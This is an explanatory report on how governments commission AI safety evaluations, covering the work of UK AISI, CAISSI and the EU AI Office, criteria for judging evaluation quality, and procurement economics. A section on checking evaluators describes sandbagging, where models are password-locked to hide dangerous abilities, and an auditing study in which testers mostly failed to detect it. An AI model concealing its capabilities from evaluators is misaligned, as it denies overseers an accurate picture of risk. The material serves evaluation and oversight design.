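# How the Way Governments Buy AI Safety Evaluations Affects Their Quality

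## What governments buy when they commission an AI safety evaluation

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. Governments test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because a model that writes software well may also help someone break into a company's network, and one that can answer virology questions may help someone make a virus. Britain and the United States have each set up a public institute to run these evaluations, and the European Commission has an office with legal powers to do so. All three can use outside suppliers as well as their own staff.

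Each time a developer prepares a release, an institute has a budget, some staff and perhaps a few weeks to evaluate the model. It can do the testing itself, pay someone else to do it, or divide the work. If it pays someone, it must decide whether to fix the price and deliverables at the start, whether to have several suppliers compete, and who may change the plan once testing has begun. These terms plausibly affect the quality of the evaluation, and they probably matter more for some parts than for others, because an evaluation consists of quite different goods.

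### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation starts with a threat model, which describes who might do harm, by what steps, and at which steps AI would make a difference. The pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) gives a short one: states can control nuclear threats by controlling fissile material, but the raw materials of biological threats are abundant in nature, so the skill to carry out complex protocols is one of the main barriers. Under this threat model, a useful test measures whether AI supplies that skill.

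Governments also buy test questions and task environments. In October 2026 Scale, an AI data company, published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem through a partnership with CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI evaluation center. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it should help agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry. A task environment is a simulated setting where the model has to act. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the UK institute has tested Anthropic and OpenAI models on a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Questions are probably the easiest part to buy, since the buyer can count and inspect them on delivery. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute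 of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organizations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every objective.

Human studies measure "uplift", or how much access to AI changes what people can do. They need volunteers, premises, and ethics and safety procedures, and they often take months. Expert red-teaming needs fewer people, but they are specialists who are harder to find. They spend days trying to get dangerous help from a model or get past its safeguards, improvising as they go.

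Evaluators need computing power and software that gives the model tools, runs it many times and records what it does. Sometimes they also need ways to test without exposing secrets. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) notes that CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit, to develop evaluation methods that keep data confidential.

The last part is judgment. Someone has to decide what a person could do with a model that scores 70% on a virology test, and how much that matters, before the score can count as a finding about risk.

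### One biological evaluation, from threat model to finding

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran what they describe as the largest public randomized trial of its kind. Their threat model was a newcomer to biology who tries to build a virus from its known genetic sequence without human help. Volunteers could not safely do this with a dangerous virus, so the team substituted five tasks that together resemble the procedure: handling small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus that gene-therapy researchers use routinely, and measuring RNA. The main outcome, which the team registered in advance, was completing all of the middle three tasks, which formed the core sequence.

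Setting the test conditions took many more decisions. The team recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant reagents. Assessors scored the results blind against fixed thresholds. The threshold for cell culture was three successive transfers of the cells with more than 85% of them alive.

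Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it. For cell culture alone, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the team tracked. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but were poor at DNA assembly, often supplying wrong sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

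A government still has to interpret these results, which officials could fairly report as either "no significant uplift" or "probably some". Only nine people finished, so the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with AI cutting success to about a quarter or more than doubling it. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

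Research by the UK institute suggests a larger effect. AI made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus than the internet alone did, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute assessed written protocols, whereas Hong and colleagues measured finished laboratory work. Either type of study would meet a government's order for "an uplift study in virology".

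### Six criteria of quality

Validity is the degree to which a test measures the danger that the buyer cares about. An evaluation that infers laboratory danger from quiz scores lacks it. METR (2026), an AI evaluation nonprofit, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet a trial that summer found no significant gain in completed work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury et al., 2026) adopts an older division of validity into four parts: whether a difference is statistically sound, whether the AI caused it, whether the tasks represent what the study is meant to measure, and whether the result carries over to other people and settings. A study can do well on the first two and still mislead on the others.

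Strength of elicitation is how hard the evaluators worked to get the model to show its full ability, using tools, prompts, training or computing time. The most obvious mistake is to run a model with its safeguards on and record its refusals as inability. Edwards reports that developers often give CAISSI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which avoids this mistake. A subtler mistake would be to treat the novices' results in DNA assembly as the limit of what the models could do for a more skilled user.

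Risk coverage is the share of serious dangers that the evaluation tests for. A model that passes a thorough hacking test may still pose biological dangers that nobody tested for.

Timeliness means the findings arrive while someone can still act on them. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory sessions on 22 August 2025 and dated their paper 18 February 2026, almost six months later. That delay is reasonable for science but too long for a decision about releasing the models they tested.

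Independence means that people with a stake in the result don't influence the evaluator. It is lost when a developer picks and pays the firm that assesses its model. Government institutes run some tests of their own, though they mostly depend on developers for access, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) goes too far when it argues that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations run by companies or by vendors they select.

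Reproducibility means that another team could repeat the test and get the same result. Other teams cannot repeat a test if the report omits the model version, the tools or the number of attempts. People without a security clearance cannot repeat one that uses a classified benchmark. NIST wrote in January 2026 that consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility were "only beginning to emerge".

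The criteria conflict with one another. Keeping test questions secret protects validity by stopping developers from tuning models to them, but it makes results harder to reproduce. A laboratory study improves validity but takes longer. A buying arrangement can therefore be good for one criterion and bad for another, so a claim that it yields "better" evaluations means little unless it specifies which criteria improve.

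### Who tests, and by what right

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organization inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says it has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023. Its work covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of people. UK AISI advertises "priority access to top models" to recruits, but that access depends on developers' consent. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's pre-release testing as voluntary for now, but says the government's role is more institutionalized than in the American framework.

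CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of NIST. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and CAISI until autumn 2026. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators and to lead unclassified evaluations of national-security risks, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models. If the developer has published the weights, as China's Z.ai did with GLM-5.2, CAISSI can download the model without an agreement.

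CAISI needs a developer's agreement to test unreleased American models. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in 2024. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson told Axios that the two older partnerships continued under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The agreements allow testing before and after release. According to Edwards, they also allow work in classified settings and let evaluators from other agencies take part through an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of the announcement.

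A month later, President Trump opened a second American route. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, his executive order of 2 June 2026, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. Participation is voluntary. The order states no penalty for staying out and expressly disclaims any licensing requirement.

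The short time the government has access to the model limits which evaluations anyone can buy. Eight weeks of laboratory sessions, not counting planning or analysis, would take nearly twice that time. The classified process also covers only cyber capabilities, which leaves biology and chemistry to CAISI's separate agreements. The administration finalized the tests in early August, but a White House official gave no details of the metrics or of how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

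The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and is the only one of the three that can compel access. Article 92 of the Act lets it evaluate a model, after consulting a board of member states' representatives, either to check a provider's compliance when the documents it has obtained are not enough or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither purpose ties the evaluation to a release date, so Article 92 works more like an inspection power than a pre-release check.

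Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, which gives an outside evaluator's work a legal basis. In the UK and the US, by contrast, a supplier can test an unreleased model only as far as the developer allows, however well the government has drafted the supplier's contract.

### The arrangements to compare

Governments have six main ways to pay for the parts of an evaluation:

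- A fixed-scope contract sets the deliverables, and usually the price, before work starts.
- Flexible contracts leave room for change: a framework agreement gives approved suppliers standing terms under which the buyer places separate orders, and a cost-reimbursement contract pays allowable costs plus a fee.
- A consortium brings many organizations together under common terms, so that the buyer can draw on them as members.
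- Prizes, contests and bounties pay whoever produces the result.
- A research program on the model of DARPA and IARPA, the US defense and intelligence research agencies, funds several teams to attack one hard problem and tests their work along the way.
- A standing team has permanent funding for staff, computing and tools, and can evaluate a model without a new purchase.

Nobody has yet given the same frontier model to evaluators working under different arrangements and compared their findings, so the case for or against each arrangement rests on weaker evidence. Procurement economics predicts how suppliers respond when a buyer can check some kinds of quality and not others, but it predicts the direction of an effect more reliably than its size. Defense and intelligence agencies have decades of records on testing under different contracts, though mostly for systems that change far more slowly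 than AI models. The closest evidence is the AI institutes' own contracts and results. These cover only a few years, and they show what happened under the arrangement an institute chose, not how another would have performed.

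## Why the quality of an evaluation is hard to write into a contract

When an evaluator reports that a model can break into a corporate network, the buyer can check the claim by having someone else rerun the attack from the evaluator's record. A report that the model cannot break in is much harder to check. The model may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have used poor tools or given up too early, and the report can look the same in either case.

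A weak test can produce much lower results than a strong one. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark of realistic cybersecurity tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 completed 11.0% of tasks on a budget of $5 each and 19.2% on $10. An evaluator who halved the budget would have reported a success rate little more than half as high without writing anything false. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, cites work by METR in which changes in elicitation (how testers draw out a model's abilities) affected results on some tasks much more than changes of model version did. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current tests are generally not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability.

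A buyer could write the computing budget into the contract, and probably should. *CT0* (2026), a report on a cybersecurity model, argues that a score on the hacking benchmark Cybench reflects the budget as much as the model when the score is reported without the budget. But no single spending rule suits every test. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rises with spending. On a defensive benchmark, BOTS v1, it found that the most expensive runs did not necessarily score best. Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score there with roughly a tenth of the tokens (units of text) that the DeepSeek runs used.

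Elicitation also takes more than money. Someone has to work out why the model got stuck, then rewrite the prompt or build the missing tool. A contract can require this work, but a supplier can do all of it badly and still comply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes the same weakness in one developer's safety policy. The developer promised to use prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools to avoid underestimating its models. The paper gave the policy 50% on this point because the developer never justified why its efforts would match those of a real attacker.

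Economists call this kind of quality non-contractible because no court or contract officer could verify it, even if buyer and supplier both recognize it. The six criteria differ in how easily a contract can specify them. A contract can easily set a delivery date, and it can secure much of reproducibility by requiring a full record of the test. It can list the risks to cover, though not how deeply to probe each one, and it can forbid some conflicts of interest. Validity and strength of elicitation are the hardest to specify, and an evaluation that lacks either is of little use even if it is delivered on time.

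### Paying for what the buyer can count

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out what happens when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks. Their main example is the proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

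A person who can move time freely between two tasks will spend the next hour on whichever pays more, and so will work on both only if an extra hour on each pays the same. An employer that cannot measure one task cannot reward it, so if it wants both done, it cannot offer extra pay for the other either. When the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract in this analysis is therefore a fixed wage, even if the worker doesn't mind risk.

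Suppose an evaluator has 100 hours to divide between writing test items (e₁) and elicitation (e₂), and the work is worth 2√(e₁·e₂) to the buyer, so each activity is useless without the other. If the buyer pays a flat fee, the evaluator has no reason to favor either activity and accepts the buyer's request to split the time evenly, which makes the work worth 2√(50·50) = 100. If the buyer pays per item, the evaluator spends every hour writing items. The buyer then receives twice as many items, but the work is worth 2√(100·0) = 0.

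The most important assumption behind this result is that the evaluator works the full 100 hours for a flat fee. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will work willingly up to some limit and need incentives only beyond it. But a supplier that would rather put its staff on another client's project might do very little for a flat fee. The formula also undervalues some evaluations, since a simple knowledge quiz has some value even with minimal elicitation. Finally, work on the measurable task may make the other task easier. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that rewarding the measurable task does less harm in that case, and may even be desirable. For example, someone who builds a simulated network for a hacking test probably learns where models tend to get stuck.

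The evaluator may also care about the result, out of concern for the mission or for their reputation. Suppose they care as much about one unit of value to the buyer as about one hour's pay for items. They will then spend about 72 hours on items and 28 on elicitation, and the value falls only to 89. If the hour's pay matters three times as much to them as the unit of value, they spend about 8 hours on elicitation and the value is 55. At ten times, the value is about 20. Caring about the result therefore keeps the value from falling to zero, but high enough piece rates can still eliminate most of it. Reputation protects quality less reliably than commitment to the mission, because it works only if buyers eventually find out who tested well.

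Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones. A government could pay one supplier per question and a different team a flat rate for elicitation. But the quality of questions is also hard to see. A supplier paid for 500 virology questions can write 500 whose answers are in any textbook, so the buyer would need experts to inspect them. Manufacturers that use piece rates often monitor quality closely for the same reason.

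Deadlines raise a similar problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that contracts for home remodeling seldom reward finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive, whereas contracts for commercial construction often do. They explain that commercial buyers can specify and monitor the quality of the building, so the builder cannot easily make up time by doing worse work. A buyer of evaluations is more like the homeowner. If it imposes a heavy penalty for lateness, the evaluator will probably save time on elicitation, where the buyer is least likely to notice.

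### Who gains from cutting costs

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines when a government should provide a service with its own staff and when it should contract it out. In their analysis, whoever runs the service can work on cutting costs, which usually lowers quality somewhat, or on improving quality, and the contract covers neither. A private contractor can cut costs without approval and keep the savings, but must bargain with the government to be paid for an improvement. A public employee needs approval for both, and gets a smaller share of the gains if the government could replace them and still use their idea.

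Suppose, for example, that the manager of an evaluation could save $40,000 by using junior red-teamers instead of experienced ones. The change would make the evaluation worth $35,000 less, and arranging it would take effort worth $10,000. A contractor would come out $30,000 ahead and make the change, although the overall result would be a loss of $5,000. A public employee would not make it, because they could bargain only over the $5,000 difference between the savings and the lost value, which is less than the effort is worth.

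Suppose the manager could also develop a better elicitation method, worth $30,000 after its running costs, for another $10,000 of effort. The contractor would develop it, because bargaining would bring in half the gain, $15,000. An employee whom the government could not replace would do the same. But if the government could keep half the benefit without the employee, the employee's share would fall to $7,500, too little to justify the effort. In total, the contractor produces a net gain of $15,000, the irreplaceable employee produces $20,000, and the replaceable employee produces nothing.

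Hart and colleagues use this trade-off to derive when contracting out is better than in-house provision. Contracting out is better when cost-cutting does little damage to quality, or when there are few costs to cut and public employees have weak incentives. In-house provision is better when the damage nearly cancels the savings and either innovation matters little or public employees have almost as much reason to innovate as contractors. Contractors always cost less, but the quality of their work may be higher or lower.

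On this reasoning, Hart and colleagues would leave weapons to private firms, since the government can specify how a weapon must perform and innovation is very important. They would keep foreign policy inside government, because nobody can say in advance what it will require and a contractor could charge for every change in policy. Software for running tests, computing infrastructure and test questions that the buyer can inspect are more like weapons, because the buyer can specify what it needs.

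Contracting for elicitation looks more like contracting for prisons, the main case in "The Proper Scope of Government". The American Correctional Association had 463 standards for adult prisons, but most of them required written policies and procedures without specifying results. At an immigration detention center in New Jersey, the contract specified the types of workers that the operator, ESMOR, should employ. ESMOR interpreted this loosely and hired guards whose previous job was guarding goods in warehouses. It also broke the contract's training terms, and the immigration service did too little to enforce them. When a riot broke out in 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. Similarly, a supplier could interpret a clause requiring "experienced red-teamers" loosely, or officials could fail to enforce it.

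New methods matter a great deal in elicitation, unlike in running a prison. This favors contractors, so the theory does not settle who should do the work. The theory also assumes that the government can recognize quality even though it cannot prove it in court. If officials can't tell good elicitation from bad, a contractor earns nothing by developing the better method. In-house provision loses its advantage too, because officials who see $40,000 in savings and no damage will approve the junior team unless someone who understands the work can refuse the cut.

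Hart and colleagues' analysis implies that scarce skills strengthen the case for public evaluators, because they would be hard to replace. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* disputes this, tracing public managers' weak incentives to their lack of control, which it attributes to softer budget constraints. If so, an institute that hires rare experts but gives them little say over how they test would gain less than that analysis implies.

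Stockholm's ambulance service is an unusually good test of the theory. Dispatchers send ambulances without regard to who owns them, so chance largely decides whether a caller gets a public or a private crew. Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022), in *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms*, compared patients who called from the same residential block. Private crews responded to dispatches 8% faster and reached patients 7% faster. The contracts covered response times, with fines for slow departures, but set no terms for patients' survival. About 31% of patients died within three years, and a private ambulance raised that figure by 0.42 percentage points. Private crews also left 32% more patients at home. Knutsson and Tyrefors suggest that the private firms held down costs through longer hours, more temporary workers and less training. They estimate that the lost years of life were worth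 considerably more than the savings.

Knutsson and Tyrefors needed records from 2009 to 2016 to measure this difference in Stockholm, which opened its ambulance service to competition in 1993. An AI institute would have perhaps dozens of evaluations to compare, too few to detect such a small difference between suppliers.

Evidence from Swedish elderly care suggests the opposite. In *Privatization and quality*, Bergman, Johansson and colleagues (2016) studied the opening of care homes to private providers between 1990 and 2009. An earlier version of the paper reports that procurement from private providers raised survival and reduced the cost per resident. Knutsson and Tyrefors think the results may differ because elderly people can choose a home, whereas emergency callers cannot choose an ambulance. The public cannot choose who evaluates AI models either, so the ambulance case is the closer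 comparison. An institute can switch suppliers on the public's behalf, but only if it can judge their work. A Swedish research project, IFN's *Procure Better*, is examining whether stricter requirements and a more expert buyer have solved the problem in Stockholm's ambulance contracts.

### Which services American cities contract out

Levin and Tadelis (2010), in *Contracting for Government Services*, studied how US cities decide whether to provide a service themselves or buy it. Their 2007 working paper uses surveys of 1,043 cities. In 60% of cases city employees alone provided the service, in 20% private contractors did at least part of the work, and in 12% the city contracted with another public agency. Levin and Tadelis also asked 23 city managers to rate 30 services on how hard it was to measure quality, how unpredictable the work was and how hard it would be to replace a supplier, then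 combined these ratings into a single score for contracting difficulty.

When this score was one standard deviation higher, cities were 8 to 10 percentage points less likely to use a private contractor, a fall of roughly 40% from the average. Crime prevention and patrol had the highest score, and almost no city contracted it out to a private firm. Vehicle towing was among the easiest services to contract for, and private firms did it in 81% of the cities that provided it. Cities were also more likely to keep a service in-house if residents were sensitive to its quality.

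Legal services were an exception. They were harder than average to contract for, yet 58% of cities bought them from private firms. Levin and Tadelis attribute this to cities usually paying lawyers for their time rather than for results. The same approach could work for elicitation. A government that lacks the right experts can buy their time and direct their work without defining a good result in advance. This advantage is also part of the theoretical case for cost-reimbursement contracts.

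AI evaluations would probably score as difficult on all three ratings, since their quality is hard to measure, each new model changes the work and suppliers are few. If institutes behaved like cities, they would do most of this work in-house. That doesn't show that they should, because Levin and Tadelis had no systematic data on service quality and could show only what cities chose, not whether those choices worked out. Politics also affected the choices, with appointed managers' cities contracting out somewhat more than those with elected mayors. Because the three ratings rose and fell together, the data cannot show which difficulty matters most.

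Cities can also hire people to trim trees or read meters more easily than an AI institute can hire virologists and equip a laboratory. The smallest cities are probably a better comparison. When a service was hard to contract for, they turned mainly to other public agencies, perhaps because they were too small to provide it efficiently themselves. For an AI institute, the equivalent would be a government laboratory that already has the staff and safety equipment. Cities were also more likely to contract out a service if they already contracted out others, which suggests that writing and managing contracts is a skill buyers can learn.

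### How a buyer can check the evaluator

The theory is less discouraging if the buyer can observe some of the hidden quality. It could, for instance, plant a flaw and see whether the evaluator finds it. To do this, it would train a model to perform badly on dangerous tasks unless the prompt contains a password, then give the model to the evaluator without the password. The buyer can unlock the ability, so if the evaluator reports that the model is harmless, a contract officer can verify that the report is wrong.

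In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe a test they ran at UK AISI with the AI safety organization FAR.AI and Anthropic. Testers had to identify which models were sandbagging, meaning concealing what they could do. They had 240 person-hours for five models, not counting preparation, and still misjudged most of them. Their most effective technique, training a model on correct answers, brought out hidden abilities but sometimes also improved honest models, which made those models look suspicious.

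Since a specialist team did this badly, a buyer should not treat every missed flaw as negligence. A fairer check would give several suppliers the same models and compare their results. It would need to include honest models, to catch evaluators who report a flaw in every model. It would also need more than a handful of flaws, because an evaluator who finds each flaw only half the time will still find all three in a set of three one time in eight. The buyer also needs a model that it can retrain. Taylor and colleagues used Meta's openly available Llama 3.3, but for an unreleased model the developer would have to make the altered copy or let the government do so.

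Planted flaws may not resemble real ones. Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities locked behind a password may be easier to bring out than abilities that a model conceals for reasons of its own. If the government paid for each planted flaw found, suppliers would also learn to look for planted flaws in particular. Planted flaws are therefore better suited to deciding which suppliers may bid than to setting their pay.

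Alternatively, the buyer can have a second team test the same model without seeing the first team's results. If the second team gets the model to do something the first team reported it could not do, the buyer has proof that the first test was too weak. If the second team also finds nothing, the buyer learns less, because both teams may have missed the same thing. Suppose each team would miss a certain danger 30% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it 9% of the time, but if they use the same methods, both could miss it close to 30% of the time.

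Comparable testing takes a lot of work. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by government bodies from eight countries and the European Commission. For the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the participants translated tasks into eight languages, wrote the simulated tools by hand so that every run would get consistent responses, and had both people and AI models grade the results. Common materials like these help show whether a result is reproducible and whether graders agree. They are less useful for checking elicitation, since every team inherits the same limitations. To check elicitation, the buyer should give the second team the same question and let it choose its own methods.

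Repeating every evaluation would roughly double the cost and might not fit into the time a developer allows for access. Repeating a random sample is cheaper and can still deter careless work if suppliers don't know which evaluations the buyer will check. Random re-checks were one part of a reform in the Indian state of Gujarat that led pollution auditors to report more truthfully.

Members of the public sometimes expose a weak evaluation after a developer releases the model. Many people try things that the evaluator never thought of, and some publish what they find. This costs the government little, but it comes too late for the release decision, and some problems are never found or published. A government could hold back part of the evaluator's fee for a year in case problems appear, though small nonprofits might not be able to afford the wait.

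A later discovery does not prove that the evaluator was careless either, because tools and prompting methods improve after the test. To judge whether the evaluator was careless, a second team would have to repeat the original test with the methods available at the time. The contract should therefore require the evaluator to keep the prompts, tools, logs and spending records, and the government would need to arrange for the developer to keep the tested version of the model available.

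## Fixed-scope contracts

UK AISI bought several of its first outside evaluations under fixed-scope contracts or something close to them. These contracts give officials a budget they can defend and a list to check the delivered work against. But officials have to know what they want months before they see the model.

### From statement of work to acceptance

The purchase begins with a statement of work. One of UK AISI's larger early purchases was a £950,000 contract for chemistry and biology evaluations, which its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), awarded to the consultancy Deloitte. According to DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025), the supplier would write questions and tasks, develop grading rubrics, provide experts to set a human baseline and grade answers, and support studies of human uplift. Writing such a list helps risk coverage, because officials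 have to name the dangers they want tested and can see which ones are missing. It also helps reproducibility if the buyer demands logs, model versions and file formats that its own staff can run. Validity is more at risk, because if officials start from the wrong threat model, every supplier will bid to build the wrong test.

Suppliers then prepare bids. They need details of the test to set a price, but publishing those details also lets AI developers train for it. Withholding them will probably raise bids, since suppliers charge for uncertainty. This is also a good time to protect independence by requiring bidders to disclose which developers they work for.

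The buyer has its best chance to secure strong elicitation when it scores bids, because several suppliers are still competing. It can assess named staff, ask for sample questions, or give each bidder a model with a hidden ability and see who finds it. These checks affect the result less when price carries more weight. Many public buyers give the cheapest bid full marks for price and mark the others down in proportion. Suppose one bidder offers junior staff for £600,000 and earns 60 out of 100 for quality, while another offers experienced red-teamers for £900,000 and earns 90. If price counts for 30% of the total, the experienced team wins by 83 points to 72. If it counts for 60%, the junior team wins by 84 to 76. The junior team wins whenever price counts for more than about 47%.

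Awarding a fixed-scope contract can take months. DSIT signed the £950,000 contract on 10 February 2025. Judging by its serial number, the original tender notice came out in about mid-August 2024, so the procurement took roughly six months. A contract for surveys of how attackers might get around models' safeguards took less time. According to DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024), bids were due on 16 September and work began eight weeks later, on 11 November. Both waits exceed the 30 days of early access under the American classified process, so a buyer that wants to use a fixed-scope competition to build up a stock of tests must start it before the model arrives.

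Finally, the supplier delivers the work and the buyer decides whether to accept it. In one contract, DSIT ordered non-public "capture-the-flag" scenarios, which are hacking exercises with a hidden target, and benchmark scenarios for testing the safeguards of AI agents. An official can count the scenarios, run them and confirm that each has a solution, but it takes an expert to judge whether they resemble attacks that matter. Acceptance usually ends the supplier's main obligations, so unless the contract includes later support, the buyer has to fix any flaw that appears when it tests the next frontier model.

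### The cost of changing the plan

*Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) gives the standard economic account of when to fix a price. In its model, the buyer first decides how much to spend on the design. A thorough design is expensive but leaves less to renegotiate later. With a fixed price, the supplier keeps whatever it saves, so it controls costs well. But if the plan has to change, the two sides must agree on a new price, and by then the buyer has no other bidders to turn to. With cost reimbursement, the supplier has little reason to economize, but there is less to negotiate because the buyer pays for extra work as it arises.

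A fixed price suits a simple project because it is cheap to design in full. A full design for a complex project would cost too much, so the buyer leaves gaps, expects changes, and does better with cost reimbursement. In their working paper, Bajari and Tadelis (2000) extend this argument to the choice between making and buying, and conclude that in-house production is better for more complex products.

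Suppose a job costs 100 under cost reimbursement. A fixed price would save 15, but a redesign would add 40 in renegotiation costs. The extra work itself costs the same under either contract, so it doesn't affect the comparison. If p is the chance of a redesign, the expected cost under the fixed price is 85 + 40p, so the fixed price is cheaper only if p is less than 15/40, or 0.375.

The chance that something forces a redesign grows with the length of the contract. If the risk is 5% a month, a fixed price is worthwhile for contracts of up to about nine months. At 10% a month, the limit is about four and a half months. A buyer can therefore keep the advantages of a fixed price by dividing the work into short contracts, although it then has to run more procurements.

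The calculation leaves out the value of improvements the buyer turns down, a loss that probably matters more for evaluations than the cost of haggling. If a redesign would make the evaluation worth 30 more but add 40 to the bill, the buyer may sensibly keep the old plan. The government is then left with an outdated test and is 30 worse off than if it could have made the change at no charge. The accounts won't show this loss, because the project finished on budget.

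Highway contracts in California give an idea of how large these costs can be. The state's engineers estimate how much of each item a job will need, such as 25,000 tons of asphalt, and contractors bid a price per unit. The lowest total wins, but the actual quantities almost never match the estimates. In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014) estimated that the resulting "adaptation costs" were 7.5% to 14% of the winning bid. These are the costs of a change beyond the extra work itself, including disrupted schedules, haggling and disputes. Contractors' markups from market power and private information were much smaller.

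Nobody records adaptation costs directly, so the estimate comes from how contractors bid. If contractors expect a change to add a dollar of profit, competition should make them bid a dollar less. In an earlier draft covering 414 contracts from 1999 and 2000, Bajari and colleagues (2007) found that for certain changes contractors instead raised their bids by about two dollars for every dollar they expected to receive. They evidently expected these changes to cost them far more than the state would pay. The published article uses data up to 2005, according to Collin's *Adaption Costs in Public Procurement Auctions*, a master's thesis exercise that reworks the data.

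In the invented job above, adaptation costs at the Californian rate would be about 7 to 14, less than the 15 that the fixed price saves. A fixed price can therefore still save money overall when changes are expensive. But paving is a mature trade, and the final payment in the draft's sample exceeded the winning bid by an average of $155,092, only about 5% of the estimated cost. A contract to test a model that does not exist yet will probably change more.

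In the highway study's model, a contractor that expects the state to deduct $1,000 for late or defective work raises its bid by $1,000 plus the cost of the dispute. An institute that threatens deductions for missed deliverables should therefore expect bidders to raise their prices to cover them.

Suppliers can also game unit prices. A supplier that expects an institute to need more expert grading than the institute estimated could quote a high price for grading and a low one for writing questions, which would raise its income without raising its total bid. The Californian evidence suggests that this is a minor problem. When the quantity of an item was going to exceed the estimate by 10%, contractors raised its price by only about a quarter of 1%, perhaps because the state can reject bids that look lopsided.

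Private owners can skip competitive bidding and negotiate with a builder they trust. *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2009) examines when they do so, using private building contracts in Northern California from 1995 to 2000. It concludes that auctions may perform poorly when a project is complex, its design is incomplete and few bidders are available. Auctions may also stifle communication, preventing the buyer from using the contractor's expertise in designing the project. All of this probably applies to elicitation, where the people who know which tests are worth running often work for the suppliers.

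This evidence comes from the choices of private construction clients, who spend their own money. A government that negotiates with one supplier gives up open bidding's protection against favoritism and has no rival offer to compare the price against.

### UK AISI's contracts in 2024

In early 2024, UK AISI awarded contracts directly to single suppliers. DSIT (2024) gave FutureHouse, a San Francisco organization, a contract for "tool-enabled bio evals", saying that for technical reasons nobody else could supply them. DSIT's *Automated benchmarking and red line knowledge identification (Chem)* (2024) gives the same reason for choosing Signature Science, an American company, to work on chemistry benchmarks and "red line" knowledge. In another notice, DSIT (2024) reported a direct award to Pattern Labs for cyber evaluation, analysis of safeguards and advice.

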